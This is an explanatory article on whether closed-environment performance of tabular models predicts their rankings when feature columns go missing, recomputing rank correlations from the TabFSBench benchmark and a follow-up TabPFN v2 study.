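# Does performance in closed environments predict how tabular models cope with feature shift?

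## What is feature shift, and how are tabular models tested under it?

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet. Each row describes one case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column holds one property of every case. The column to be predicted is called the target, and the others are called features. A tabular model is a program that uses rows with known targets to predict the targets of new rows. If the target is a category, such as "heart disease" or "no heart disease", the task is classification. If it is a number, such as the price of a laptop, the task is regression.

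Developers usually choose among tabular models by holding back some rows, training each candidate on the rest, and ranking the candidates by how well they predict the held-back rows. Those rows have the same columns as the training rows and come from the same source. In use, a sensor can fail, or a doctor may not order a test, and the model then has to predict without a column it relied on in training. A feature shift is a change in the set of available columns between training and testing.

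*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is a benchmark for this situation, meaning a fixed set of datasets and tests on which researchers can compare models. Its abstract lists three main observations, one of which is that performance in closed environments correlates with performance under feature shift. How useful that observation is depends on how the test works and exactly which measures are correlated.

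### The models

The benchmark covers 24 models: three based on decision trees, eighteen that its developers class as deep learning, one general language model and two language models adapted to tables. The 24 models use columns in rather different ways.

A decision tree sorts a row by a series of thresholds and attaches a prediction to each final branch. For example, it might check whether a patient's maximum heart rate is below 120 and, if so, whether the patient is over 60. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost are the three boosted-tree programs in the test.

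A neural network passes the columns through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between the layers. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the basic form. ResNet adds connections that skip layers. FT-Transformer turns each column into a vector and then combines the vectors using attention, a learned rule for how much each vector contributes to the others.

TabR and ModernNCA are also neural networks, but they can be called nearest-neighbour networks because they use the training rows when making predictions. The network maps each row to a point in a learned space, then makes a prediction for a new row using the targets of nearby training rows.

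A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the remaining rows without training on that table. TabPFN is the example here. The TabFSBench project page specifies TabPFN's first version, and Cheng and colleagues added results for the second in March 2025.

Finally, language models can read a row as text, such as "The patient is 61 years old, female, with a resting blood pressure of 140." The benchmark's users fine-tune Llama3-8B, a general language model that Meta released in April 2024, on text versions of the tables. TabLLM and UniPredict are frameworks that adapt language models to tabular prediction. UniPredict first trains on many datasets to build knowledge that might carry over to a new one.

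Models that read rows as text have an advantage when a column disappears, because the prompt can leave that column out. An MLP has weights for every training column and cannot run on a row that lacks one, so the evaluator has to fill in a number, and the benchmark partly measures the effect of that choice.

### Closed and open environments

*Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) lists four things that conventional studies hold constant: the set of classes, the features, the data distribution, and the training objective. Zhou calls an environment open if any of these can change after training. For ranking tabular models, a closed environment is a test with the same columns and data distribution as in training. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption slightly differently, as a stationary environment and a model that stays fixed once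 deployed. TabFSBench relaxes only the assumption of a stationary environment, changing the columns while keeping the trained model fixed.

Zhou's running example is a model that uses signals from sensors in a forest to detect tree disease. Suppose the training table has ten columns, one for each sensor.

- The battery of sensor 4 runs out. The test table has nine of the ten training columns. This is feature decrement.
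- Foresters install an eleventh sensor. The test table has a column that the training table lacked. This is feature increment.
- All ten sensors work, but the model learned from summer readings and now receives winter ones. The columns are the same and the data in them have changed. This is distribution shift.

A sensor that breaks but keeps sending the same reading would fall under distribution shift, since its column is still in the table. The distinction between feature shift and distribution shift depends on which columns the table contains, so it indicates little about how serious a fault is.

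Zhou writes the first two cases in set notation. The training features are the union of a vanishing set and a surviving set, and the later features are the union of the surviving set and a new set. In pure decrement, the new set is empty. The model can still use only the features in the surviving set, so if that set is empty, the earlier training generally doesn't help. Zhou's setting is more demanding than TabFSBench's because the data arrive as a stream and the model should update itself as they arrive.

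Cheng and colleagues test decrement and leave increment out. A model trained on ten columns has no place for an eleventh, so the standard practice is to cut the new column off before prediction. What remains is the original ten columns, and the model returns exactly the predictions it would have made anyway. Its score cannot change, and there is nothing to rank. (A model that retrains on the new column might well improve, but that is a test of retraining.)

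### How a test runs

TabFSBench has twelve datasets, four for each of three kinds of task. The row and column counts below come from its project page. The shift level is the share of columns removed at test time. The table's last column is calculated, and gives the largest number of different column sets that could be removed at any single shift level.

| Dataset | Task | Rows | Columns | Most column sets at one level |
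| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| credit | two classes | 1,000 | 20 | 184,756 |
| electricity | two classes | 45,312 | 8 | 70 |
| heart | two classes | 918 | 11 | 462 |
| MiniBooNE | two classes | 72,998 | 50 | over 100 trillion |
| Iris | three classes | 150 | 4 | 6 |
| penguins | three classes | 345 | 6 | 20 |
| eye_movements | four classes | 10,936 | 27 | about 20 million |
| jannis | four classes | 83,733 | 54 | over 1 quadrillion |
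| abalone | regression | 4,178 | 8 | 70 |
| bike | regression | 10,886 | 9 | 126 |
| concrete | regression | 1,031 | 8 | 70 |
| laptop | regression | 1,275 | 22 | 705,432 |

The model trains once, on the complete training table. Its score on the complete test table is its closed score, and the order of the models by that score is the closed ranking. The tester then removes columns from the test table, fills the holes by a fixed rule, runs the same trained model again and records the shifted score. Four scenarios determine which columns go:

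- *Single*: one column at a time, each in its turn.
- *Most relevant*: columns go in order of their correlation with the target, strongest first, until none is left.
- *Least relevant*: the same, weakest first.
- *Random*: at each shift level, many different sets of columns of the same size go in turn, and the shifted score is an average over them.

Relevance here means the Pearson correlation between a column and the target, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line. This measure is crude, because a column with a U-shaped relation to the target can have a correlation near zero and still be valuable to a tree or a network. It is still a reasonable guide on these datasets, where Cheng and colleagues find that the summed correlations of the removed columns track the loss of performance with a coefficient of 0.74.

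In the random scenario, Cheng and colleagues cap the number of column sets at 10,000 per level. The cap never applies to seven of the twelve datasets. Heart, for example, has eleven columns, so there are only 462 ways to remove six of them. For the other five datasets, the random results at the middle levels come from a sample. The precision of an average depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the share of possible sets it covers, so sampling is less of a concern than it might seem from the quadrillion in the table.

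Shift levels are hard to compare across datasets. Removing one column is a 25% shift on Iris but about a 2% shift on jannis, so the low end of a curve averaged over all twelve datasets includes no results from Iris.

For classification the score is accuracy, the share of test rows for which the model names the right class. For regression it is the root mean squared error, or RMSE: square the error on each row, average the squares, take the square root. To compare a model with itself, Cheng and colleagues use the relative change, which is the gap:

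gap = (shifted score − closed score) / closed score

A model whose accuracy drops from 0.88 to 0.66 has a gap of −0.25. A model whose RMSE rises from 4 to 6 has a gap of +0.5, which is also a loss because a higher RMSE is worse. Dividing by the closed score removes the units, so errors in laptop prices and bicycle rentals can be averaged together, but it also makes the gap depend on the closed score.

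### What goes into the holes

TabFSBench uses mean imputation, filling a missing numerical column with its mean in the training data and a missing categorical column with its most frequent category. Many of the models cannot run on a row with a column missing. If every model receives the same filled table, differences between their scores come from the models and not from how the missing values were filled.

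The table below shows the rule applied to one row. The column names come from the heart dataset, the patient is invented, and the fill-in values are rounded and only illustrative.

| Column | Patient's row | Stress test missing | All columns missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 61 | 61 | 54 |
| Sex | female | female | male |
| Chest pain | atypical | atypical | none |
| Resting blood pressure | 140 | 140 | 132 |
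| Cholesterol | 240 | 240 | 199 |
| High fasting blood sugar (0 or 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Resting ECG | normal | normal | normal |
| Maximum heart rate | 112 | 137 | 137 |
| Angina during exercise | yes | no | no |
| ST depression | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ST slope | flat | flat | flat |

(ST depression and ST slope describe a segment of the ECG curve during exercise.)

In the third column, the filled row makes the patient look healthier than she is. Her low maximum heart rate has become average, and her angina during exercise is recorded as absent. The slope of the ST segment is correct only because hers is the most common value. Nothing in the row marks these entries as guesses, so the model treats them like measurements. In the last column, the rule also produces a blood-sugar flag of 0.23, a value no patient can have.

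Mean imputation therefore removes information and introduces combinations of values that may never occur in the training data. For the model, feature decrement becomes a distribution shift in which some columns are constant. A score under this shift depends on both the model and the filling rule, so another rule, such as estimating the missing value from the remaining columns, could change how the models rank.

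An appendix to *TabFSBench* compares mean imputation with the models' own handling of missing columns. The evidence is thin because the mean-imputation figures match the random-removal results for the heart dataset, which means the comparison rests on one table of 918 patients. Still, Llama3-8B does better with its own handling than with mean imputation when between 30% and 80% of the columns are missing. This is plausible, since a prompt that omits a patient's stress test result is closer to the truth than one with an invented result. Using mean imputation for every model treats them uniformly, but it removes the one advantage a language model has, which is that it can read a row with columns left out.

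### When every column is gone

At a shift level of 100%, the rule replaces every entry in the test table, so every patient has the same values as the 54-year-old man in the last column above. Because the rows are identical, a model returns the same prediction for all of them.

The possible scores then depend only on the test data. If 55% of the test patients have heart disease, a model that predicts disease for everybody has an accuracy of 0.55, and one that predicts health for everybody has 0.45. These are the only possible values, so ranking 24 models by accuracy gives at most two groups of tied models. In regression, the squared RMSE equals the variance of the target plus the squared difference between the constant prediction and the target's mean. The lowest possible RMSE is therefore the standard deviation of the target, which a model reaches by predicting the mean.

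Besides accuracy, the heart results include the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. With all columns removed, every patient's row is identical, so a model should give all patients the same risk. Every comparison is then a tie, and the ROC-AUC must be 0.5. *TabFSBench* reports exactly 0.500 for 22 of the 24 models, but 0.732 for TabLLM and 0.856 for UniPredict. Either some information about the patients still reached these two models, or the figures contain an error. In both cases, their scores at high shift levels on this dataset are not comparable with the rest and are not good evidence that tabular language models cope well with missing columns.

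### Columns that vanish together

The random scenario treats columns as if each could fail independently. That may be close to the truth for separately powered sensors in a forest, but it usually isn't for patient data. An appendix to *TabFSBench* describes how columns in the heart dataset disappear in groups, because a patient who misses an examination lacks all the values it would have supplied. Missing the resting ECG empties only the resting-ECG column, but missing the stress test empties four: maximum heart rate, angina during exercise, ST depression and ST slope.

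Removing four columns at random almost never reproduces that. There are 330 ways to choose four columns out of eleven, and only one removes all four columns from the stress test. In 301 of them, at least two of the stress-test columns remain. The remaining columns are likely to carry much of the same information as any that were removed, since all four describe how one heart behaved under load. Removing all four leaves the model without these substitutes.

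So the average over random sets can understate the effect of a missed examination, even at the same shift level (36%). It can also rank the models wrongly for this purpose. A model that spreads its weight over all four exercise columns is well protected against losing any two of them but has no protection against losing all four, while a model that relies on age, sex and chest pain would be barely affected. The most-relevant scenario comes closer to a bad case, but it removes columns in order of correlation, and the four columns from one examination may not be adjacent in that order.

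Patients who miss a stress test may also differ from those who take it. They may be too frail for a treadmill, or so obviously well that no doctor asked for the test. TabFSBench instead removes a column from every test row, whether the patient is sick or healthy, which is more like a clinic without a treadmill than one where some patients skip an appointment.

### Three readings of "predicts"

The statement that a closed score predicts a model's "robustness" can refer to at least three different claims, and the same results can support one of them and contradict another.

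*The order of scores persists.* The claim is that, across the whole ranking, models that score higher with all columns present also tend to score higher with columns removed.

*Closed leaders lose less.* Models with higher closed scores have smaller gaps. This claim is about how much scores change, not directly about which models score highest under feature shift.

*The best model in the closed environment, where all columns are present, is still the best when some are missing.* Someone who will deploy a single model cares mostly about this claim.

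The usual tool for the first claim is Spearman's rank correlation. Replace the scores in each condition by ranks, take for each model the difference *d* between its two ranks, and compute, for *n* models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an example with five invented models.

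| Model | Closed accuracy | Closed rank | Shifted accuracy | Shifted rank | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.74 | 3 | −18% |
| B | 0.88 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 | −9% |
| C | 0.86 | 3 | 0.66 | 5 | −23% |
| D | 0.84 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 | −8% |
| E | 0.82 | 5 | 0.70 | 4 | −15% |

The rank differences are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, and the order persists weakly. Ranking the models by how little accuracy they lose gives D, B, E, A, C. The squared differences from the closed ranking now add up to 26, so ρ = −0.3. Models that rank higher in the closed environment therefore tend to score somewhat better after the shift, but they also tend to lose somewhat more accuracy. Model A, the closed winner, ends up third, six points of accuracy below model B.

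The coefficient is also 0.3 for five real models (TabR, ModernNCA, CatBoost, TabPFN and the MLP) when their accuracies on the heart dataset in *TabFSBench* with all columns present are compared with their accuracies after six of the eleven columns are removed at random. With so few models, this is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 41 have a coefficient of at least 0.3 with any given order, so a coefficient this high would occur by chance about a third of the time. With all 24 models, it would occur by chance roughly 8% of the time.

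High rank correlation does not settle the other two claims either. If the best of 24 models in the closed environment falls to sixth place under feature shift, the five models behind it each move up one, and the rest keep their places, the coefficient is still 0.987. Conversely, if the best of five models keeps its place and the other four reverse their order, the coefficient is exactly 0.

The way the gap is calculated works against the claim that leaders lose less. At a shift level of 100%, two models that both predict the more common class have the same accuracy, say 0.55. A model that started at 0.90 has then lost 39%, and one that started at 0.80 has lost 31%. The better model has the larger gap because it started higher, whatever its design. Something similar is bound to happen at high shift levels below 100%, where scores converge. A model that leads in the closed environment can therefore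 have a large gap and still be the best choice at every shift level below 100%, while a small gap may only reflect a low starting accuracy.

The observation by Cheng and colleagues falls under the first of the three claims. The TabFSBench project page compares each model's performance in the closed environment with its average performance across all degrees of shift. That average can rise or fall with the closed-environment score even when scores at individual degrees of shift follow a different pattern. The comparison also doesn't show how much performance models lose, or whether the best model in the closed environment stays best under shift.

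## Does the closed ranking carry over in TabFSBench?

Cheng and colleagues support their third observation with one scatter plot of closed scores against average shifted scores from the random scenario. They see that models that do better in closed environments also tend to do relatively well when columns are missing. From this they infer a positive correlation and suggest that raising closed scores may be a first step towards better scores under feature shift. They also call for a rigorous theoretical study of the link.

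TabFSBench does not quantify the trend, although it does quantify its second observation. Neither the caption nor the discussion of this plot gives a coefficient, and the project page and conference listing repeat the claim without one, so readers cannot tell how strong the correlation is.

The wording of the claim also varies. In the observation's heading, closed performance correlates with feature-shift "performance", which means only that closed leaders still tend to score higher under shift. In the explanation below the heading, and in the lay summary on the conference listing, it correlates with "robustness". Cheng and colleagues define robustness earlier in the paper as the gap, so by their definition the explanation means that closed leaders lose less.

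Both versions can be checked, because *TabFSBench* also contains the rank and the average gap of every model at several shift levels.

### The order at each shift level

Cheng and colleagues rank the models separately for two-class tasks, tasks with three or four classes, and regression, at shift levels from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. The 100% level is not useful here because all test rows are then identical. Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they merge four datasets into one ranking, or which scenario the ranks come from. The gaps they publish for the same levels are too small to come from most-relevant removal and too large to come from least-relevant removal, which leaves the random scenario, also used in the scatter plot.

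These are the ranks for the two-class tasks. The models named here for the first time are all neural networks. The last column is the squared difference between the rank at 0% and the rank at 20%.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Squared difference, 0% to 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernNCA | 1 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 441 |
| CatBoost | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 13 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 100 |
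| TabR | 4 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 19 | 100 |
| LightGBM | 5 | 10 | 21 | 22 | 22 | 25 |
| Llama3-8B | 6 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| TabPFN | 7 | 5 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| SAINT | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| TabLLM | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| TANGOS | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| ResNet | 11 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| DCNv2 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| MLP | 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| SwitchTab | 14 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
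| UniPredict | 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 144 |
| FT-Transformer | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 1 |
| TabCaps | 17 | 17 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| AutoInt | 18 | 16 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| DANets | 19 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| SNN | 20 | 21 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 1 |
| TabNet | 21 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 4 |
| NODE | 22 | 23 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 1 |
| GrowNet | 23 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 9 |
| TabTransformer | 24 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

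The squared differences add up to 926. With 24 models, the rank correlation between the closed ranking and the ranking at 20% is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 926 / (24 × (24² − 1)) = 1 − 5,556 / 13,800 ≈ 0.60

The table below applies the same calculation to the other published ranks. *TabFSBench* reports none of these coefficients. The regression row has 20 models because TabPFN, TabCaps, TabLLM and UniPredict only handle classification in this benchmark.

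| Task | Models | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes | 24 | 0.60 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Three or four classes | 24 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Regression | 20 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Two unrelated rankings of 24 models produce a coefficient beyond ±0.41 about 5% of the time. By that standard, the closed ranking carries over to a 20% shift on all three kinds of task. On two-class tasks, it has no detectable relationship with the order from 40% onwards. It still predicts the order up to 60% with three or four classes, and up to 80% in regression. The third observation therefore holds for part of the data, which a plot of averages over all shift levels cannot show.

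### Which models change places

On the two-class tasks, a few models account for most of the reduction in the correlation. ModernNCA, the nearest-neighbour network that leads the closed ranking, drops to 22nd at 20%, and its squared rank difference of 441 is almost half of the total across all models. Without ModernNCA, the coefficient at 20% would be 0.77.

At 40%, three more of the closed top five have fallen: XGBoost from 3rd to 23rd, LightGBM from 5th to 21st and TabR from 4th to 16th. Leaving out all four fallen models and reranking the other 20 raises the coefficients at 40%, 60% and 80% from 0.14, −0.02 and −0.05 to 0.73, 0.62 and 0.51. The closed ranking therefore holds up fairly well below the very top. However, this calculation overstates how well it holds up, because it excludes models based on where they ended up. It is also of little use for choosing a model, since the four it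 leaves out are the ones that someone reading the closed ranking would be most likely to pick.

CatBoost is the exception among the leaders. It ranks 2nd with all columns present, then 1st, 4th, 5th and 5th, even though it is a boosted-tree model like XGBoost and LightGBM. SAINT, a network that applies attention to rows as well as columns, rises from 8th to 2nd and then to 1st. SwitchTab, which learns to separate what a row shares with other rows from what is specific to it, rises from 14th to 4th.

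The most striking rise is UniPredict's, from 15th to 1st at 60%, but it is weak evidence because UniPredict and TabLLM both get impossible scores when every column is removed. This happens on heart and also on the electricity dataset, where the task is to predict whether the price is up or down. On electricity, TabLLM still has an accuracy of 0.851 and a ROC-AUC of 0.835 with no columns, and UniPredict has a ROC-AUC of 0.803.

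Fortunately, the correlations hardly depend on these two. For the remaining 22 models, the coefficients on two-class tasks are 0.64, 0.15, −0.03 and −0.07.

The other tasks show the same pattern, but less strongly. With three or four classes, ModernNCA is still 1st at 20% and 4th at 40%, then drops to 16th and 22nd. LightGBM falls from 6th to last. In regression, most of the leaders stay near the top for longer. CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost start in the top three places and are 1st, 3rd and 4th at 40%. XGBoost drops sharply only at 80%, from 6th to 20th.

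The table below shows which model comes first at each level. The name in brackets is the best model when TabLLM and UniPredict are left out.

| Task | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes | ModernNCA | CatBoost | SAINT | UniPredict (SAINT) | TabLLM (SAINT) |
| Three or four classes | ModernNCA | ModernNCA | UniPredict (CatBoost) | UniPredict (SwitchTab) | UniPredict (SwitchTab) |
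| Regression | CatBoost | CatBoost | CatBoost | CatBoost | TabR |

The model that ranks first in the closed environment for each kind of task stays first in four of the twelve shifted rankings, three of them in regression. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the same ranks that no model is consistently the best under feature shift. CatBoost comes closest, ranking in the top six in eleven of the twelve and 17th in the other (three or four classes at 80% shift). It also ranks high in the closed environment, first in regression and second in both kinds of classification, but a user who chose the top closed model for each task would have used ModernNCA for all classification.

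### Closed leaders lose more

If "robustness" means the gap, the published gaps contradict the third observation, because models with high closed scores lose more accuracy than models with low ones. On two-class tasks at a 20% shift, ModernNCA loses 16.1% of its accuracy, XGBoost 7.6%, LightGBM 6.5% and TabR 6.2%. Near the bottom of the closed ranking, TabTransformer loses 1.6%, GrowNet 1.0% and NODE 0.9%.

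The correlation between the models' closed ranking and their ranking by size of loss, largest first, measures this. Models with equal losses share the average of their ranks. A positive coefficient means that models that rank higher in the closed environment tend to lose more.

| Task | 20% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Three or four classes | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Regression | 0.91 | 0.94 |

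At 80% the coefficient is still 0.71 for two classes and 0.96 for regression.

A couple of the gaps behind this table look doubtful. On tasks with three or four classes and 20% of the columns missing, UniPredict loses the most accuracy of any model (13.5%) but rises from 4th place to 2nd, passing CatBoost, which loses 4.3%, and TabLLM, which loses 0.7%. That could happen if UniPredict's loss fell mainly on a dataset where its accuracy was already low, but a misprint seems at least as likely. It is also hard to explain why Llama3-8B's regression error is 23% lower with a fifth of the columns missing but 44% higher with two fifths missing. The pattern does not depend on these cases, since it is just as clear among the tree-based models and ordinary neural networks.

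Part of this is built into the measure, because a model that has learned little from the columns loses little when they are removed. On regression tasks, removing every column (a shift level of 100%) raises error by an average of only 0.6% for TabTransformer, 0.9% for NODE, 1.1% for DANets and 1.3% for SwitchTab. These four models come last in the closed ranking for regression. CatBoost's error rises by 167%, because it had made good use of the columns.

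The credit dataset has an even more extreme case. In the random scenario, DANets, SwitchTab, TANGOS, FT-Transformer and SAINT each have an accuracy of exactly 0.695 at every shift level, from no columns removed to all of them, so their gap is always zero. A model that gives every applicant the same answer would have the same accuracy. TabNet improves from 0.525 with all columns to 0.695 with none, a gap of +32%. Averaging such figures with those from the other three two-class datasets makes weak models look steadier than they are.

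### How both statements can be true

Cheng and colleagues similarly remark that some models sacrifice closed performance for robustness. NODE, DANets and TabTransformer have some of the smallest gaps but rank low. This seems at first to contradict the third observation, that models with good closed scores also have good scores under feature shift.

A leading model can lose more accuracy than its rivals and still stay ahead if its initial lead was large enough. CatBoost and NODE, a network modelled on decision trees, show where this holds and where it stops holding. These are their accuracies on the electricity dataset in the random scenario.

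| Columns removed (of 8) | CatBoost | NODE | CatBoost's gap | NODE's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.880 | 0.633 | | |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.621 | −10.5% | −1.9% |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.610 | −18.7% | −3.7% |
| 3 | 0.651 | 0.599 | −26.1% | −5.3% |
| 4 | 0.593 | 0.598 | −32.7% | −5.4% |
| 5 | 0.541 | 0.589 | −38.5% | −7.0% |

After one column has gone, CatBoost has lost over five times as much as NODE in relative terms, and it is still almost 17 points more accurate. In general, model A stays ahead of model B as long as

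closed score of A / closed score of B > (1 + gap of B) / (1 + gap of A)

The left side is fixed at 0.880 / 0.633 = 1.39. The right side is 1.10 with one column removed, 1.28 with three, and 1.41 with four, at which point NODE moves ahead. But NODE's accuracy is then only 0.598, less than three points above the 0.572 achieved by always predicting the more common class.

The same pattern holds across the 20 models on regression tasks. At a 40% shift, their order is almost unchanged (0.97), and the models that performed best in the closed environment have also lost the most (0.94). CatBoost still ranks first although its error has risen by 64%, while TabTransformer ranks 18th with a rise of only 0.2%. Both remarks by Cheng and colleagues are therefore true for regression, as long as the third observation refers to scores. On two-class tasks at the same shift level, the leaders have lost enough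 to erase their initial advantage, and the original order no longer holds.

The gap alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model. Ranking by gap at 20% would put NODE first on two-class tasks, although it is 23rd of 24 by accuracy at that level.

### The check on single datasets

Each rank so far combines four datasets, and the combined order may not hold for any one of them. An appendix to *TabFSBench* gives every model's accuracy on single datasets. The table below uses these accuracies to repeat the calculation for heart and electricity in the random scenario, at the numbers of removed columns closest to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

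| Dataset | About 20% | About 40% | About 60% | About 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart (11 columns) | 0.93 (2 removed) | 0.88 (4 removed) | 0.75 (7 removed) | 0.61 (9 removed) |
| Electricity (8 columns) | 0.24 (2 removed) | −0.19 (3 removed) | −0.32 (5 removed) | −0.40 (6 removed) |

On heart, the closed ranking predicts the order of the models well even with seven of the eleven columns missing. TabR leads the closed ranking, is still first with two columns removed, and is second with four removed, less than half a point behind SwitchTab. On electricity, the closed ranking has almost no predictive value once two columns are removed, and the order tends to reverse as more are removed.

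How well ModernNCA keeps its closed ranking depends on the dataset. On heart, it ranks 2nd with all columns (accuracy 0.880) and ties for 3rd with four removed (0.842). On electricity, it ranks 1st with all columns (0.941), but its accuracy falls to 0.664 with two removed and 0.564 with three. With three removed, it ranks 24th of 24 and is less accurate than a model that always predicts the more common class.

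Low starting scores among the other models don't explain this. One way to allow for them is to measure how much of its advantage over that constant answer each model keeps. With two columns removed from electricity, ModernNCA keeps 25% of its advantage and the plain MLP keeps 72%. With four removed from heart, the figures are 89% and 91%. The leader therefore loses much more of what it had learned than the MLP does on electricity, but about the same share on heart.

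At a 20% shift, ModernNCA's published two-class loss is 16%, but it loses only 1.5% on credit and 3.5% on heart. If the published figure is a plain average over the four datasets, almost all of the loss comes from electricity and MiniBooNE (a particle-physics dataset with 50 columns). MiniBooNE's loss would then be roughly 30% to 40%. The combined two-class ranking, which places ModernNCA 22nd, would mislead a user whose data resembles the heart dataset.

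The credit dataset is less suitable for this check because many networks tie at 0.695 and the models do not seem to have been tested on the same rows. With all columns removed, the tree programs and TabPFN have an accuracy of 0.723 and most networks have 0.695, which cannot both be the share of the more common class in one test set. This gap of almost three points is large compared with the differences between models on this dataset. On heart and electricity, the corresponding figures for the tree programs and the networks agree to within half a point, so the comparison is sounder there.

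CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM take the first three places on two much wider datasets, Nomao and Madelon, both with all columns present and with 90% of them removed. Nomao has 118 columns, and the task is to predict whether two business records refer to the same place. Madelon is artificial and has 500 columns, 480 of them noise. Boosted trees therefore don't always collapse the way XGBoost and LightGBM did on the two-class tasks.

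However, this evidence has a serious flaw. At a shift level of 100%, the three tree models have accuracies between 0.874 and 0.892 on nomao, where always predicting the same class gives 0.713. On madelon, CatBoost's accuracy rises from 0.547 at 90% to 0.841 at 100%. No model could reach these accuracies if all test rows were identical, as they should be at 100%, so some columns may have remained in the test data for the tree models.

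Even within one dataset, an average over random sets of columns hides how much the results depend on which column is missing. When electricity is missing only the column least correlated with the target (−0.006), ModernNCA drops from 0.941 to 0.705 and from 1st place to a tie for 15th. CatBoost drops from 3rd to 19th, while the MLP loses only two points. The column evidently matters a great deal to some models, even though its linear correlation with the target is close to zero.

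Something similar happens on Heart, despite its high coefficients. Removing the column most strongly correlated with the target lowers CatBoost from 0.879 to 0.663 and from 3rd place to 18th, while TabR stays first at 0.853. CatBoost recovers to 0.779 when the next three most correlated columns are also removed.

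## Do later tests on tabular foundation models agree?

The rankings so far come from one benchmark and mostly from the first version of TabPFN. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies the random-removal test from *TabFSBench* to the second version and six other models. The same team wrote both papers and used the same twelve datasets, so the newer study extends the benchmark to another model but is not an independent check.

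TabPFN v2 applies attention across rows and columns, so it can relate a table's columns to one another and compare a new row with labelled ones. Four of the six models it is compared with (XGBoost, CatBoost, the MLP and ModernNCA) were already in the benchmark. The two additions are RandomForest, which trains many decision trees independently and combines their predictions, and RealMLP, an MLP with an improved architecture and better default settings.

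### Seven models on the same test

These are the average accuracies on the four two-class datasets.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.764 | 0.714 | 0.631 |
| ModernNCA | 0.869 | 0.708 | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.540 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.725 | 0.635 | 0.556 |
| XGBoost | 0.842 | 0.766 | 0.624 | 0.581 | 0.514 |
| RandomForest | 0.838 | 0.764 | 0.622 | 0.583 | 0.464 |
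| RealMLP | 0.813 | 0.744 | 0.666 | 0.672 | 0.563 |
| MLP | 0.805 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.698 | 0.620 |

CatBoost and ModernNCA have the same accuracy in the closed environment, but they are almost 13 points apart when 20% of the columns are missing. Someone choosing between them by closed accuracy could not have predicted that gap. The MLP has the lowest closed accuracy but ranks second once 40% or more of the columns are missing.

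The next table gives the rank correlation between the closed ranking and each shifted ranking, calculated from the published averages. CatBoost and ModernNCA tie for first in the closed ranking for two classes.

| Task | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| Three or four classes | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Regression | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.86 | −0.86 |

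With seven models, a coefficient has to be beyond about ±0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the two-class values is near that. They fit the earlier result that the closed ranking is a poor predictor of the order from 40% onwards, but they could not establish it alone. At 20%, the coefficient is well below the 0.60 for the benchmark's 24 models, mainly because ModernNCA's fall from joint first to last has more effect among seven models. Without ModernNCA, it would be 0.66.

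For tasks with three or four classes, the ranking in closed environments again predicts the ranking under shift well at 20% and 40%, then less well at larger shifts. The two papers disagree on regression. The benchmark's ranks give coefficients above 0.9 up to a 60% shift, while in the newer averages the ranking nearly reverses.

TabPFN v2 behaves much like the first version on the two-class tasks. The first version is ahead of the MLP at the start and at 20%, but behind it from 40% onwards. TabPFN v2 also falls behind the MLP between 20% and 40%.

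On two-class tasks, TabPFN v2 is in the middle of the group for accuracy lost when columns are missing. It loses more than CatBoost and the MLP, but less than RandomForest, XGBoost and ModernNCA at every level from 20% to 80% of columns missing. At 20%, only CatBoost is more accurate. Cheng and colleagues contrast TabPFN v2 with CatBoost and the MLP and conclude that it is especially vulnerable to missing columns, which is too strong given these results.

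### Relative losses, subtracted as points

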